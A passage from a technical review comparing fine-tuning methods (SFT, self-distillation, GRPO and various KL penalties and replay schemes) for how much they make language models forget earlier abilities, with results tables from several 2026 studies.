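| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | same setting |
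| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | same setting |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

SFT is competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but both methods needed careful selection of training settings. When settings were chosen only for the gain on the new task, SFT gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more points of old ability. On the bar exam, choosing the same way added a tenth of a point to SDFT's gain and three points to its loss of old ability.

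On the bar exam, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot about half as much. Its advantage is larger still if forgetting is limited to a drop of three points, in which case SDFT could gain 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. No setting in the search let SFT learn the bar exam well without substantial forgetting, so tuning does not explain the whole gap on this task. The pattern was the same with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with SFT competitive on chemistry and tool use and SDFT ahead on the bar exam.

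Two features of the search limit how far the small differences can be trusted. The tool-use test was too small to split, so Joshi and colleagues chose settings and reported scores on the same 97 questions. Gain minus drop also gives the new task as much weight as all nine older categories together, so a large loss in one category has little effect on the score. For example, the SFT model chosen on chemistry had an average drop of 1.4 points, but its instruction-following score fell by nine points while its coding score rose by nearly six.

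### What the earlier searches could have missed

Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for each model size. Their appendix gives 5e-6 for the two larger models, but Joshi and colleagues found 5e-5 for Llama 8B in the released training script. A re-run at 5e-5 lowered the MMLU score by 33 points and one at 1e-5 did not lower it, so the published drop of 38.5 points probably came from the higher rate. The re-runs used 5e-6 for GRPO, which is a tenth of the SFT rate for Llama 8B and a twentieth of the SFT rate for Llama 1B.

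They did make a small check of lower rates, training Self-SFT at 1e-4 and 1e-5 for two and ten epochs. They found that the lower rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy, even with more epochs. However, by the rough measure above, ten epochs at 1e-5 is only half as much training as two epochs at 1e-4, so the low-rate runs may have stopped too early. The check also left out the rates in between, and the best setting for Llama 1B in the re-runs used one of them, 2e-5, with a batch size of 16.

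The SDFT study ran a better search but used a worse selection rule. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5 and 5e-5 with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, which included the gentle tool-use setting. They then reported the model with the best validation score on the new task, so they would have rejected a gentle setting if another got just one more answer right. The selection rule may not explain the whole result, because Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT study reported, even when they chose settings by gain alone. They don't know why.

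*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss, because Shenfeld and colleagues swept the SFT learning rate from 1e-5 to 9e-5 and the batch size from 16 to 128, then compared the best trade-offs. Lower rates might have helped, since the best retuned setting for Llama 8B on IFEval used 5e-6. But the grid included the gentle settings that worked for chemistry and tool use in Joshi and colleagues' search, and SFT still caused a lot of forgetting, including when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on chemistry, so a badly chosen range can't explain the disagreement between the two groups. Their different benchmarks and the curve that *RL's Razor* fitted through its best runs may explain part of it, but nobody has established the cause.

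The robot experiment in *RL's Razor* covered much lower learning rates, from 1e-6 to 3e-5, and reinforcement learning still retained more than SFT. This is probably the best evidence against the view that tuning explains the whole gap, although it comes from one robot task and a very different kind of model.

### Why large steps might do more damage

According to Joshi and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had already found that smaller learning rates can reduce the forgetting of general abilities while keeping similar performance on the new task.

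Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether models trained at low learning rates forget less only because they learn less. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on a dataset of assistant conversations at several learning rates, and compared the models when they had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates still did worse on six tests of general ability.

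They then measured the angle between the main directions of each model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, which is zero if nothing has changed. At equal loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further. To find out why, they measured the loss and the angle at points along individual update steps early in training. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while the loss fell by less and less. If, for example, doubling a step doubles the rotation but lowers the loss by only 1.5 times as much, training needs two thirds as many steps to reach the same loss, and the total rotation is a third larger.

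This explanation does not involve the source of the training answers. It applies to SFT on fixed data. Matching models on training loss is stricter than the matching in most studies of forgetting, but it is not quite the comparison at issue, because two models with the same loss on the training answers can differ in accuracy on the new task.

Lower learning rates require more updates. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Forgetting in Language Models* by training very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of updates needed and brought no further benefit. They could train at a high rate without much forgetting by replaying the old data, which is an anchor on off-policy training. They also found that no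 learning rate can prevent forgetting in a small model trained on so much text that it has little spare capacity, because the model must overwrite something to learn anything new.

A small learning rate may limit learning too much when the new material is unfamiliar. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught models facts about invented authors. With ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B's score on this task rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but it lost an average of 9.6 points across four general benchmarks. With the small fixed rate that Lin and colleagues recommend, it lost 1.5 points but reached 65.8% on the task. Llama-3-8B showed the same trade-off.

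Prashant and colleagues get around this by changing the rate during training. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, one update can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁·η·√L + C₂·η²·L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The danger is greatest when the loss is high, usually at the start. Their schedule, FINCH, sets the rate in proportion to 1/√L, so the model takes small steps through unfamiliar text and larger ones as it learns. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% with no average loss on the general benchmarks. The data were fixed and off-policy throughout, and the loss function was ordinary SFT.

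The SFT baseline was chosen by its new-task score, a rule that Joshi and colleagues criticise, so a better-chosen SFT run might have shown less forgetting than 9.6 points. But the result for the small fixed learning rate shows that lowering the rate does not always prevent forgetting, at least without much longer training.

The proof also suggests how the data and the learning rate could both matter. Before the proof introduces the loss, the size of the update depends on the KL divergence from the training data to the model. That divergence is zero for the model's own unfiltered output, and small for its own correct answers if the model is usually right. The bound is therefore a product of step size and mismatch, so a developer can keep it low by taking small steps on unfamiliar answers or larger steps on answers the model might have written. An upper bound can't prove that forgetting behaves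 this way, but if it does, on-policy training should tolerate higher learning rates than SFT, and SFT should nearly match on-policy training at low ones.

### Replies from the on-policy side

Joshi and colleagues' results support the first half of that prediction. On all three tasks, the range of learning rates over which the drop grew from two points to twelve was wider for SDFT than for SFT. Beyond that range, SDFT's losses were also smaller, especially on tool use and the bar exam. A defender of on-policy data can reasonably say that this tolerance is the benefit. Developers often can't test every ability they want to keep, so a method that does less damage when settings are poorly chosen is safer.

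How useful the tolerance is depends on how much work tuning takes. Joshi and colleagues propose starting with the smallest batch and running a binary search over learning rates, moving to lower ones whenever old abilities drop by more than two points. This took four SFT runs per task instead of 21, and found the best setting for chemistry and tool use and one 2.7 points worse for the bar exam. Testing on three benchmarks led to the same settings as testing on all nine categories. Developers still have to test some old abilities because the researchers found no warning sign of forgetting in the training run itself. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training with SDFT takes about 1.9 times the resources of SFT, and Shenfeld and colleagues report about four times the training time.

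There is less evidence about reinforcement learning than about SDFT. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO in four combinations of model and task, all with Llama, and tried one setting in each. A search as thorough as the one for SFT might have found GRPO runs with larger gains or smaller drops. Three of the four combinations also used a KL penalty (β = 0.05). Only the MMLU runs with Llama 8B compare SFT with on-policy training that has no anchor.

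Joshi and colleagues do not try to explain why SFT causes forgetting. They also leave open whether the old knowledge is gone or only harder to bring out, since most of the losses were on tests that require a free-form answer. Without an explanation, their results are compatible with more than one of the other positions. Gentle settings may work because they leave the model closer to its starting point, in which case lowering the learning rate is another way to reach the nearby solutions that *RL's Razor* recommends. However, the results do rule out, at least on chemistry, tool use and MMLU with Llama 8B, the strong claim that a model must train on its own answers to learn without heavy forgetting.

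### What each position predicts

The table shows how the four positions differ in the drop they predict for each cell of the two-by-two design, at equal gain. "Tuned" means that the researcher searched learning rates and batch sizes separately for that cell and chose the settings based on both gain and drop.

| Position | On-policy, no anchor (GRPO with β = 0) | On-policy, anchor (GRPO with β above 0, SDFT) | Off-policy, no anchor (SFT on another model's answers) | Off-policy, anchor (the same SFT plus a KL term) |
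|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy data protect knowledge | Small | Small; the anchor adds little | Large, even when tuned | Larger than in either on-policy cell |
| Closeness to the starting model protects knowledge | Small, because training tends to end nearby | Small; smaller only if the anchor shortens the distance | Depends on the distance: large for unfamiliar answers, small for answers close to the model's own | As small as on-policy if the distance is as short |
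| The regularised objective protects knowledge | Small in a short run, growing in a long one | Small even in a long run, if the anchor covers the old abilities | Large, and growing with more training | Small even in a long run, on the same condition |
| Learning rate and batch size explain the gap | Small when tuned, large at harsh settings | About the same as without the anchor, when tuned | Nearly as small as on-policy, when tuned | About the same as without the anchor, when tuned |

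## Changing the objective while the model trains on its own samples

If a model keeps its old abilities because it trains on its own answers, it should keep them under almost any loss that uses those answers. Researchers have tested this by removing or reshaping the KL penalty in GRPO, and by replacing the reward with a different training signal. In all of these experiments the model generates answers to train on, though some methods also mix in stored answers.

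### The KL penalty in short runs

Chen and colleagues found similar gains and drops when they ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), except with the Llama models on IFEval. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor*, which had no KL penalty, are consistent with this finding.

Removing the KL penalty did not bring GRPO's drops close to SFT's, which reached tens of points on MMLU and Countdown, so the penalty was not what kept GRPO's drops near zero.

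The test provides much less evidence about what a penalty can do in general, because it covers only one coefficient, and a fairly weak one. In the four-answer example, plain policy gradient reaches 80% accuracy at a KL divergence of 0.38 from the starting model. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that divergence subtracts 0.02 from the reward, while the extra accuracy adds 0.40. The penalty's gradient is also zero at the start of training, because KL is at its minimum when the two models are identical, and the gradient grows only as they diverge.

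Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs, or roughly 200 to 300 batches of prompts. If GRPO hardly moves the model in that time, the penalty can have little effect. Their experiments also would not show an effect that appears only after thousands of updates, or when several new tasks follow one another.

### Five tasks in a row

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026) ran a longer test, training Qwen3-VL models on five tasks in succession: medical images, navigation, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The 2B and 4B models trained for 300 steps on the first task and 600 on each of the others. All five datasets date from May 2025 or later. The paper argues that earlier studies understated forgetting by using old datasets that the models had probably seen in pretraining. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets released two to seven years before their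 model.

The table shows average accuracy on each task right after the model trained on it, and how many points the model had lost by the end of the sequence. GSPO is closely related to GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

| Method | 2B: after each task | 2B: lost by the end | 4B: after each task | 4B: lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 22.2 | 62.8 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 55.9 | 11.6 | 59.3 | 10.9 |
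| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 6.5 | 58.7 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 14.8 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 65.3 | 11.5 | 69.7 | 2.4 |

GRPO without a penalty lost about half as much as SFT, but it still lost a lot. SFT trained on answers without reasoning, which may exaggerate its losses. Every reinforcement learning run used a learning rate of 5e-6, five times the rate Lai and colleagues used, so a lower rate might have done better.

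The KL penalty seems to have reduced forgetting in the 4B model, which learned 0.7 points less with the penalty but also lost 4.4 points less to forgetting. The paper nevertheless concludes that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only makes the model learn less. It bases this conclusion on final accuracy, which combines the effects of learning and forgetting. The penalty raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4B model and lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3% in the 2B model.

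The protection was uneven, though. Almost all of the penalty's benefit to the 4B model's final accuracy came from navigation, where the model ended at 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it. In the 2B model, the penalty cut learning by seven points, so there was less to forget, but its navigation score still fell from 25.9% to 7.9% during the next task alone.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

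*RL Forgets!* blames these losses on where GRPO computes its penalty. Let π_old be the model after an earlier task. The paper proves that later training can lower the average reward on that task by at most

B·√(H·D/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL(π_old‖π) per token. D has to come from the earlier task's prompts, along answers that π_old would write. The proof first bounds the change in reward by the total variation distance between the two models' answers. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, by which this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

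GRPO's penalty covers only the new task's prompts, which do not appear in the bound. The penalty therefore limits D only to the extent that the new prompts resemble the old ones.

The argument about what the penalty does not guarantee is sound, but the bound is too loose to predict forgetting. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, D would have to be below 0.000005 to guarantee a loss of at most five percentage points, yet a model could have a D many times larger and forget nothing.

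CPO offers more practical evidence because it doesn't need the old prompts, which developers often no longer have. After each task, it marks the weights that moved furthest, on the assumption that the task depends on them, and penalises further changes to them in later training. In the 4B model, it marks 2.5% of each weight matrix per task. CPO is otherwise the same as GSPO. Both scored about 70% after each task, but GSPO then lost 14.1 points, while CPO lost 2.4.

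The choice of weights mattered a great deal, since protecting a random set of the same size left a loss of 13.1 points. The form of the penalty mattered too. Penalising squared movement, which adds little penalty for many small changes, left a loss of 12.3 points. In the 2B model, even the full method helped only modestly. Still, the 4B result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the objective matters little once the data are on-policy, because both methods trained the model on its own samples with the same reward.

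### A penalty on correct answers only

The usual penalty holds a model to its old mistakes as well as its old successes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) works out what this costs. Suppose the starting model is right with probability q and the reward is 1 or 0. With a penalty on KL(π‖π0), the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), as in the formula for π*. With a penalty on KL(π0‖π), its accuracy is

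[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2.

Both limits stay below 100% unless the starting model was already perfect. In the four-answer example, where q is 0.4, β = 0.5 limits accuracy to 83% for the first direction and 76% for the second. At β = 0.05, the first limit is indistinguishable from 100% and the second is 97%. The objection therefore applies more to strong penalties, and to the second direction, than to the penalty Chen and colleagues tested.

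The paper's alternative, CoKL, penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. The penalty is KL(π0⁺‖π⁺), where the plus sign marks each model's distribution over its correct answers alone. In the example, the model could reach 100% accuracy with no penalty as long as A stayed three times as likely as B.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, where a reward model scored the replies. They compared GRPO runs with different penalties. The table uses the paper's separate scales for maths and chat. For maths, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score that GRPO reached without a penalty.

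| Penalty | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| KL(π‖π0), all answers | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| KL(π‖π0), correct answers | 48 / 87 | 5 / 102 | 4 / 89 |
| KL(π0‖π), all answers | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| KL(π0‖π), correct answers | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

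Penalties in the direction KL(π0‖π) recovered between 43% and 74% of the maths performance that unpenalised GRPO lost, with little or no loss in chat performance. The standard direction was much less reliable, and with the 4B model, maths fell further than it did without a penalty. A score of −340 means that it fell 4.4 times as far. That could still be a drop of fewer than ten points, if the unpenalised run lost only one or two.

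KL(π0‖π) is an average over the starting model's answers, so reducing it means storing some of those answers and training on them. These penalties therefore add replay to on-policy training, and their effect should not be credited to the direction of KL alone. CoKL also adds replay, using a separate set of prompts that the starting model had answered correctly at least once.

An ablation of CoKL suggests that nearly all of its benefit comes from replaying stored correct answers. One part of its loss raises the probability of those answers, and the other corrects for changes in overall accuracy. Without the first part, the 1.7B model's maths score on this scale fell from 75 to 4. Without the second, it fell only to 73, although chat also fell by three points. CoKL's lead over simple replay of correct answers is therefore small.

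### Forgetting within a single task

A model can also lose abilities on the task it is being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed individual prompts through training. For each prompt they compared the current success rate with the best so far, and called the average shortfall "unrecovered loss". If a model's success rate on a prompt goes from 20% to 70% and then to 50%, the shortfall for that prompt is 20 points. Average accuracy can hide such losses because gains on other prompts offset them.

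Shen and colleagues suspected that on-policy sampling itself was partly to blame. Even with a fixed set of prompts, the training data changes as the model improves. The model writes different answers, and it learns from different prompts because GRPO skips those on which all answers score the same.

To isolate this effect, they saved the answers with a positive advantage from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, once in their original order and once shuffled. They did this for six combinations of model and task, covering logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six, at 4.7 to 12.4 points compared with 2.8 to 7.2 for the shuffled runs. The ordered runs had reached higher peak accuracy, so they had more to lose, but four of the six also ended with lower accuracy than the shuffled runs. For Llama 3.2 3B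 on coding, the ordered run finished at 53.2% and the shuffled run at 57.0%.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, both runs used the same answers and the same loss, but the order that more closely imitates on-policy training caused more forgetting. This is evidence against the claim that fresher data always protect better. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers from a GRPO run caused little forgetting, and Shen and colleagues' result makes it less likely that this was because the new model stayed similar to the one that wrote the answers as both changed. However, Shen and colleagues measured forgetting on prompts from the training task, while Chen and colleagues measured it on unrelated tasks, where the order may not have the same effect.

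Shen and colleagues then added replay to GRPO itself. At each step they added an SFT loss, with a weight of 0.1, on correct answers the model had written earlier in training. This lowered unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5 and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. The exception was a set of arithmetic puzzles on which ordinary GRPO stopped learning at 31.8%, so it had little to forget. GRPO with replay reached 58.6% on the same puzzles.

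A KL penalty towards the starting model was less reliable than replay. It worked well on coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly every solvable problem given 64 attempts, and the penalty preserved most of that ability. On mathematics, it recovered less of the loss than replay did. GRPO without a penalty collapsed on mathematics at learning rates of 3e-6 and 6e-6. Adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this, while replay kept training stable.

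The difference makes sense because the penalty compares the model with the starting model, so it can protect only what the starting model could do. Replay stores solutions the model found during training, including some that the starting model would almost never have written.

### Replacing the reward with a self-teacher

These methods all keep GRPO's reward and add something to it. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) replaces the whole loss but keeps the data on-policy. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues designed it for tasks where a failed attempt produces useful information, such as a program's error message (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

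SDPO works in four steps:

1. The model, as student, writes several answers y to a prompt x.
2. The environment checks them and returns feedback f. This can be an error message or, if another attempt at the same prompt succeeded, that successful answer.
3. The same model, as teacher, reads the prompt together with the feedback and recomputes the probability of every token in the student's answer. It writes nothing new.
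4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each token.

In its basic form, the loss is

L(π) = Σ KL(π(·|x, y so far) ‖ teacher(·|x, f, y so far)),

summed over the tokens of an answer that the student wrote. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric relative of KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it makes training more stable.

In one example from the SDPO paper, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers up to n, and its answer includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rescores its answer with this feedback in context, it lowers the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range and barely changes most of the others. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage. SDPO gives each possible token its own advantage, equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.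 A token with a probability of 10% under the student and 40% under the teacher gets an advantage of about 1.4.

SDFT works in a similar way, but its teacher receives an expert's demonstration, whereas SDPO needs no expert. In both methods, the teacher's weights can stay frozen or follow the student's.

### SDPO over four tasks

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, with either GRPO or SDPO. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. Models trained this way learned slowly but ended with higher scores than the starting model in every category tested.

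SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4% on mathematics after the first task and 65.7% on science after the second, compared with 44.7% and 56.4% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had dropped to 34.4%, slightly above the starting model's 32.7%, so later training erased most of the gain in mathematics but not the original ability. Tool use fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student after each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero.

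This is not decisive evidence that on-policy data are insufficient, because the two methods also used very different learning rates, 1e-5 for SDPO and 1e-6 for GRPO. Both made the same number of updates, but SDPO used 32 prompts per update and GRPO used 8. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did, which a higher learning rate alone could explain.

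Shrinking the weight changes after training also helped preserve accuracy on other subjects. Wang and colleagues took the changes from SDPO's maths training, kept only the 16 strongest directions in each weight matrix, and halved their size. Average accuracy on other subjects rose from 0.9 points below the starting model to 0.1 below. The score on AIME, the competition they used to test mathematics, fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still well above GRPO's. A gentler SDPO run might have produced a similar trade-off.

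Wang and colleagues' comparison of teachers avoids the problem because it keeps the learning rate and the source of the data the same. In single-task maths training, the AIME score was 34.4% when the teacher moved 5% towards the student at every step. It rose to 55.0% when the teacher stayed fixed for ten steps at a time and then moved 40% of the way, which is about the same overall pace (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Scores also rose from 55.9% to 59.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 83.8% to 87.1% on a corrected version of MMLU, but barely changed on a logic test.

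Wang and colleagues think that constantly updating the teacher creates a feedback loop of errors. The student copies a quirk from the teacher, the teacher absorbs it back from the student, and the next update reinforces it at every token. Training on the student's own samples does not prevent this loop and may even sustain it.

They also offer a proof that SDPO ends further from the starting model than it has to. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model is larger than the minimum for its success rate, and the excess is exactly its KL divergence from the policy that achieves that minimum. In the four-answer example, a teacher that has just read a solution of type B might give A a probability of 20% and B 60%. The policy closest to the starting model with the same 80% success rate gives A 60% and B 20%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.33, while the teacher's is 0.77.

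The same formula applies to any policy with that success rate, including one trained with GRPO, so the proof cannot show that SDPO drifts further than GRPO. It does identify a reason SDPO could drift further, which is that the teacher favours the solution it read, even if the model would normally have solved the problem another way. GRPO tends to strengthen the solutions the model already produces most often, and under plain policy gradient the example reaches 80% accuracy at 0.38.

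### Why the original study found less forgetting

Hübotter and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about SDPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, then tested the model on instruction following, general knowledge and open-ended requests.

| Method | Programming | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |
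| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least, but the drops range only from 1.1 to 2.1 points and the published averages have no error ranges, so the retention ranking could easily be due to chance. Even SFT on the teacher's answers caused little forgetting. The safer conclusion is that SDPO learned more than GRPO without forgetting noticeably more.

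The number of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. Hübotter and colleagues trained on one task, and Wang and colleagues' single-task coding results are similar. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the LiveCodeBench score from 46.7% to 60.1%, and six of eight scores on other subjects also rose. The largest fall was 2.7 points, on GPQA. GRPO barely improved at coding in that experiment, so its good retention is less impressive. SDPO lost heavily only when the model was then trained on further tasks.

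The two groups also used different teachers. Hübotter and colleagues recommend one that updates slowly. In their programming tests, a teacher that moved 1% towards the student per step reached 49.3% and a frozen one reached 48.8%, while one that always copied the student peaked at 36.1% and eventually diverged. After 50 steps, the starting weights still make up about 60% of a 1% teacher but only 8% of a 5% teacher, so the 1% teacher pulls the student much more strongly towards the starting model. Hübotter and colleagues did not endorse the 5% teacher that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' sequence. However, the difference in update speed can't explain the losses with a frozen teacher.

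Finally, Hübotter and colleagues tested broad skills that the model had before training, while Wang and colleagues also tested skills it had only just learned, which may be more fragile. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SDPO with a frozen teacher raised the maths score by at least 15 points whichever of the four tasks the model trained on, including coding and tool use. Some of that gain must come from a general change in how the model answers. The change may be shorter reasoning, since Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. The later fall in the maths score may partly come from the model losing this way of answering.

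### What on-policy sampling guarantees

On-policy sampling does not guarantee retention. The clearest cases are the unpenalised GRPO and GSPO runs in *RL Forgets!*, because they used no unusual teacher and the damage spread beyond the five tasks. On eleven other benchmarks, the 4B model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and 50.9% with GSPO, while CPO raised it to 64.3%. The comparison of SDPO teachers supports the same conclusion at a fixed learning rate. The contrast between SDPO and GRPO is larger but is weaker evidence, because their learning rates differed tenfold.

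The explicit KL penalty is often unnecessary. Without it, Chen and colleagues' models forgot little on most tasks, and the models Wang and colleagues trained with GRPO kept their abilities through four tasks. The penalty did help the 4B model in *RL Forgets!* and the two smaller models in the CoKL experiments, but replaying old answers or protecting important weights generally worked better.

These results do not show whether on-policy data are necessary, because the anchors that worked best were added to a model that was already training on its own samples. A developer with a fixed set of answers from another model needs to know whether the anchors would also work when training on those answers.

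## Training on fixed data with an anchored loss or model-like answers

If a model can keep its old abilities only by training on its own current answers, no method that uses a fixed dataset should match reinforcement learning on both gain and drop. Some researchers have tested this by training on another model's answers with an anchor added to the loss. Others have kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the answers to resemble what the starting model would write.

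### What a KL term does to the SFT target

Suppose the next token in the demonstration is y, and the starting model gives each possible token v a probability of π0(v). Adding a forward-KL term with weight λ to the SFT loss gives

L(π) = −log π(y) + λ·KL(π0‖π).

The KL term equals −Σ π0(v)·log π(v) plus a constant, so both parts of the loss are weighted sums of −log π. Adding the weights and dividing by 1 + λ leaves a single SFT loss with the target

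r(v) = α·1[v = y] + (1 − α)·π0(v), where α = 1/(1 + λ).

Here 1[v = y] is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The ideal model therefore copies the demonstration a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model.

Under this formula, a small penalty constrains the model only weakly. Suppose the starting model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1% and another token 98%. At λ = 0.1, α is 0.91, and the target probability for the demonstrated token is still 91%. At λ = 1.86, α is 0.35, and the target probabilities are 36% for the demonstrated token and 64% for the other.

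In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive this target and test it on software agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 records of an agent fixing bugs, then tested it on 89 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and on 518 questions about science, tool use and coding. They tried only two fixed values of λ, so the results show the two ends of the trade-off but little in between.

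| Method | λ | Bugs fixed (of 89) | Other questions (of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 54 | 322 |
| SFT | 0 | 59 | 281 |
| SFT with KL term | 0.1 | 57 | 279 |
| SFT with KL term | 1.86 | 50 | 326 |
| PG-SFT | varies | 59 | 322 |

The weak penalty (λ = 0.1) did not protect the model's other abilities. The strong penalty (λ = 1.86) preserved the total score on the other questions, although the science score fell and the coding score rose. However, the model fixed fewer bugs than before training. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty does not reliably preserve abilities. The table equally supports the narrower conclusion that the first penalty was too weak to matter and the second was too strong to allow learning.

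The paper's own method, privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT), sets α separately for each turn, which is one piece of reasoning and the action that follows it. The frozen starting model scores the demonstrated tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the action. If the hint raises the tokens' average probability from 60% to 70% without lowering the probability of any token, it has closed a quarter of the distance to 100%, so α is 0.25 for that turn. Training is therefore strongest on turns whose text follows from the action, and weak on turns whose wording remains surprising even when the action is known.

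PG-SFT matched SFT on bugs and the starting model on everything else. But SFT gained only five bugs in a single run, which could be chance. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, are better evidence because it had more to learn. SFT on about 5,000 records raised its score on bugs from 18 to 31 but cut its score on the other questions from 325 to 257, mostly by damaging tool use. PG-SFT scored 27 on bugs and 326 on the other questions. Both methods trained on the same off-policy answers, so the anchored loss must account for the difference. However, both ran only at a learning rate of 5e-5, and SFT at a lower rate might have closed some of the gap.

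### An anchor that moves

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, argue that a fixed anchor keeps pulling against the new task after the model has begun to learn it. Their alternative, Anchored Learning, first trains an ordinary SFT model and freezes it. It then returns to the starting model and moves it towards the SFT model in stages. Each stage sets a target halfway between the current model and the SFT model, then trains the current model to match it.

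Anchored Learning was tested on iGSM (synthetic school mathematics), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the drop averaged over six benchmarks, four of which test coding. Several Llama scores repeat exactly from one run to another, which suggests copying errors, so the Qwen results are safer to rely on.

| Method | iGSM | MedCalc | IFEval |
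|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, learning rate 1e-5 | 81.6 / 55.4 | 44.1 / 54.5 | 29.6 / 5.5 |
| SFT, learning rate 1e-6 | 74.6 / 7.5 | 41.1 / 9.3 | 5.1 / 1.7 |
| SFT with KL term, λ = 0.2 | 42.2 / 45.2 | 22.3 / 47.9 | 10.6 / 4.9 |
| Anchored Learning | 75.2 / 3.8 | 43.0 / 6.0 | 25.4 / 2.9 |
| Self-SFT | 6.6 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 4.4 | 12.8 / 2.8 |
| Iterative-SFT | 11.0 / 0.3 | 15.7 / 5.5 | 12.8 / 3.1 |

The fixed KL term did badly again. Wang, Sun and colleagues used the reverse direction, KL(π‖π0), but the direction makes little difference at this strength. For the 1% token above, the probability that minimises the loss at λ = 0.2 is about 82% with reverse KL and 84% with forward KL. None of these published experiments tests a well-chosen fixed penalty, between the values that do nothing and the value that blocks learning.

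Lowering the learning rate reduced the drop far more than the KL term did. On iGSM, it cut the drop from 55.4 points to 7.5, but the gain was seven points smaller. Anchored Learning then halved the remaining drop. An SFT learning rate between the two might have done as well as Anchored Learning, especially on IFEval, where the model learned little at the lower rate.

Anchored Learning also probably does not work by keeping the model near its starting point. If each stage fits its target exactly and the target averages the two models' probabilities, each stage halves the starting model's remaining share, leaving 1/32, or 3%, after the five stages in these experiments. The main runs average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which shrinks the starting model's weight at the same rate. Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that the process converges to the SFT model, which on iGSM had lost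 nearly all its general ability. On the new task's prompts, then, the anchor controls only how quickly the model approaches the SFT model. If old abilities survive on other prompts, it is probably because the model changed more gradually, even though it ended up in much the same place. That would support Joshi and colleagues' emphasis on training settings as much as it supports anchoring.

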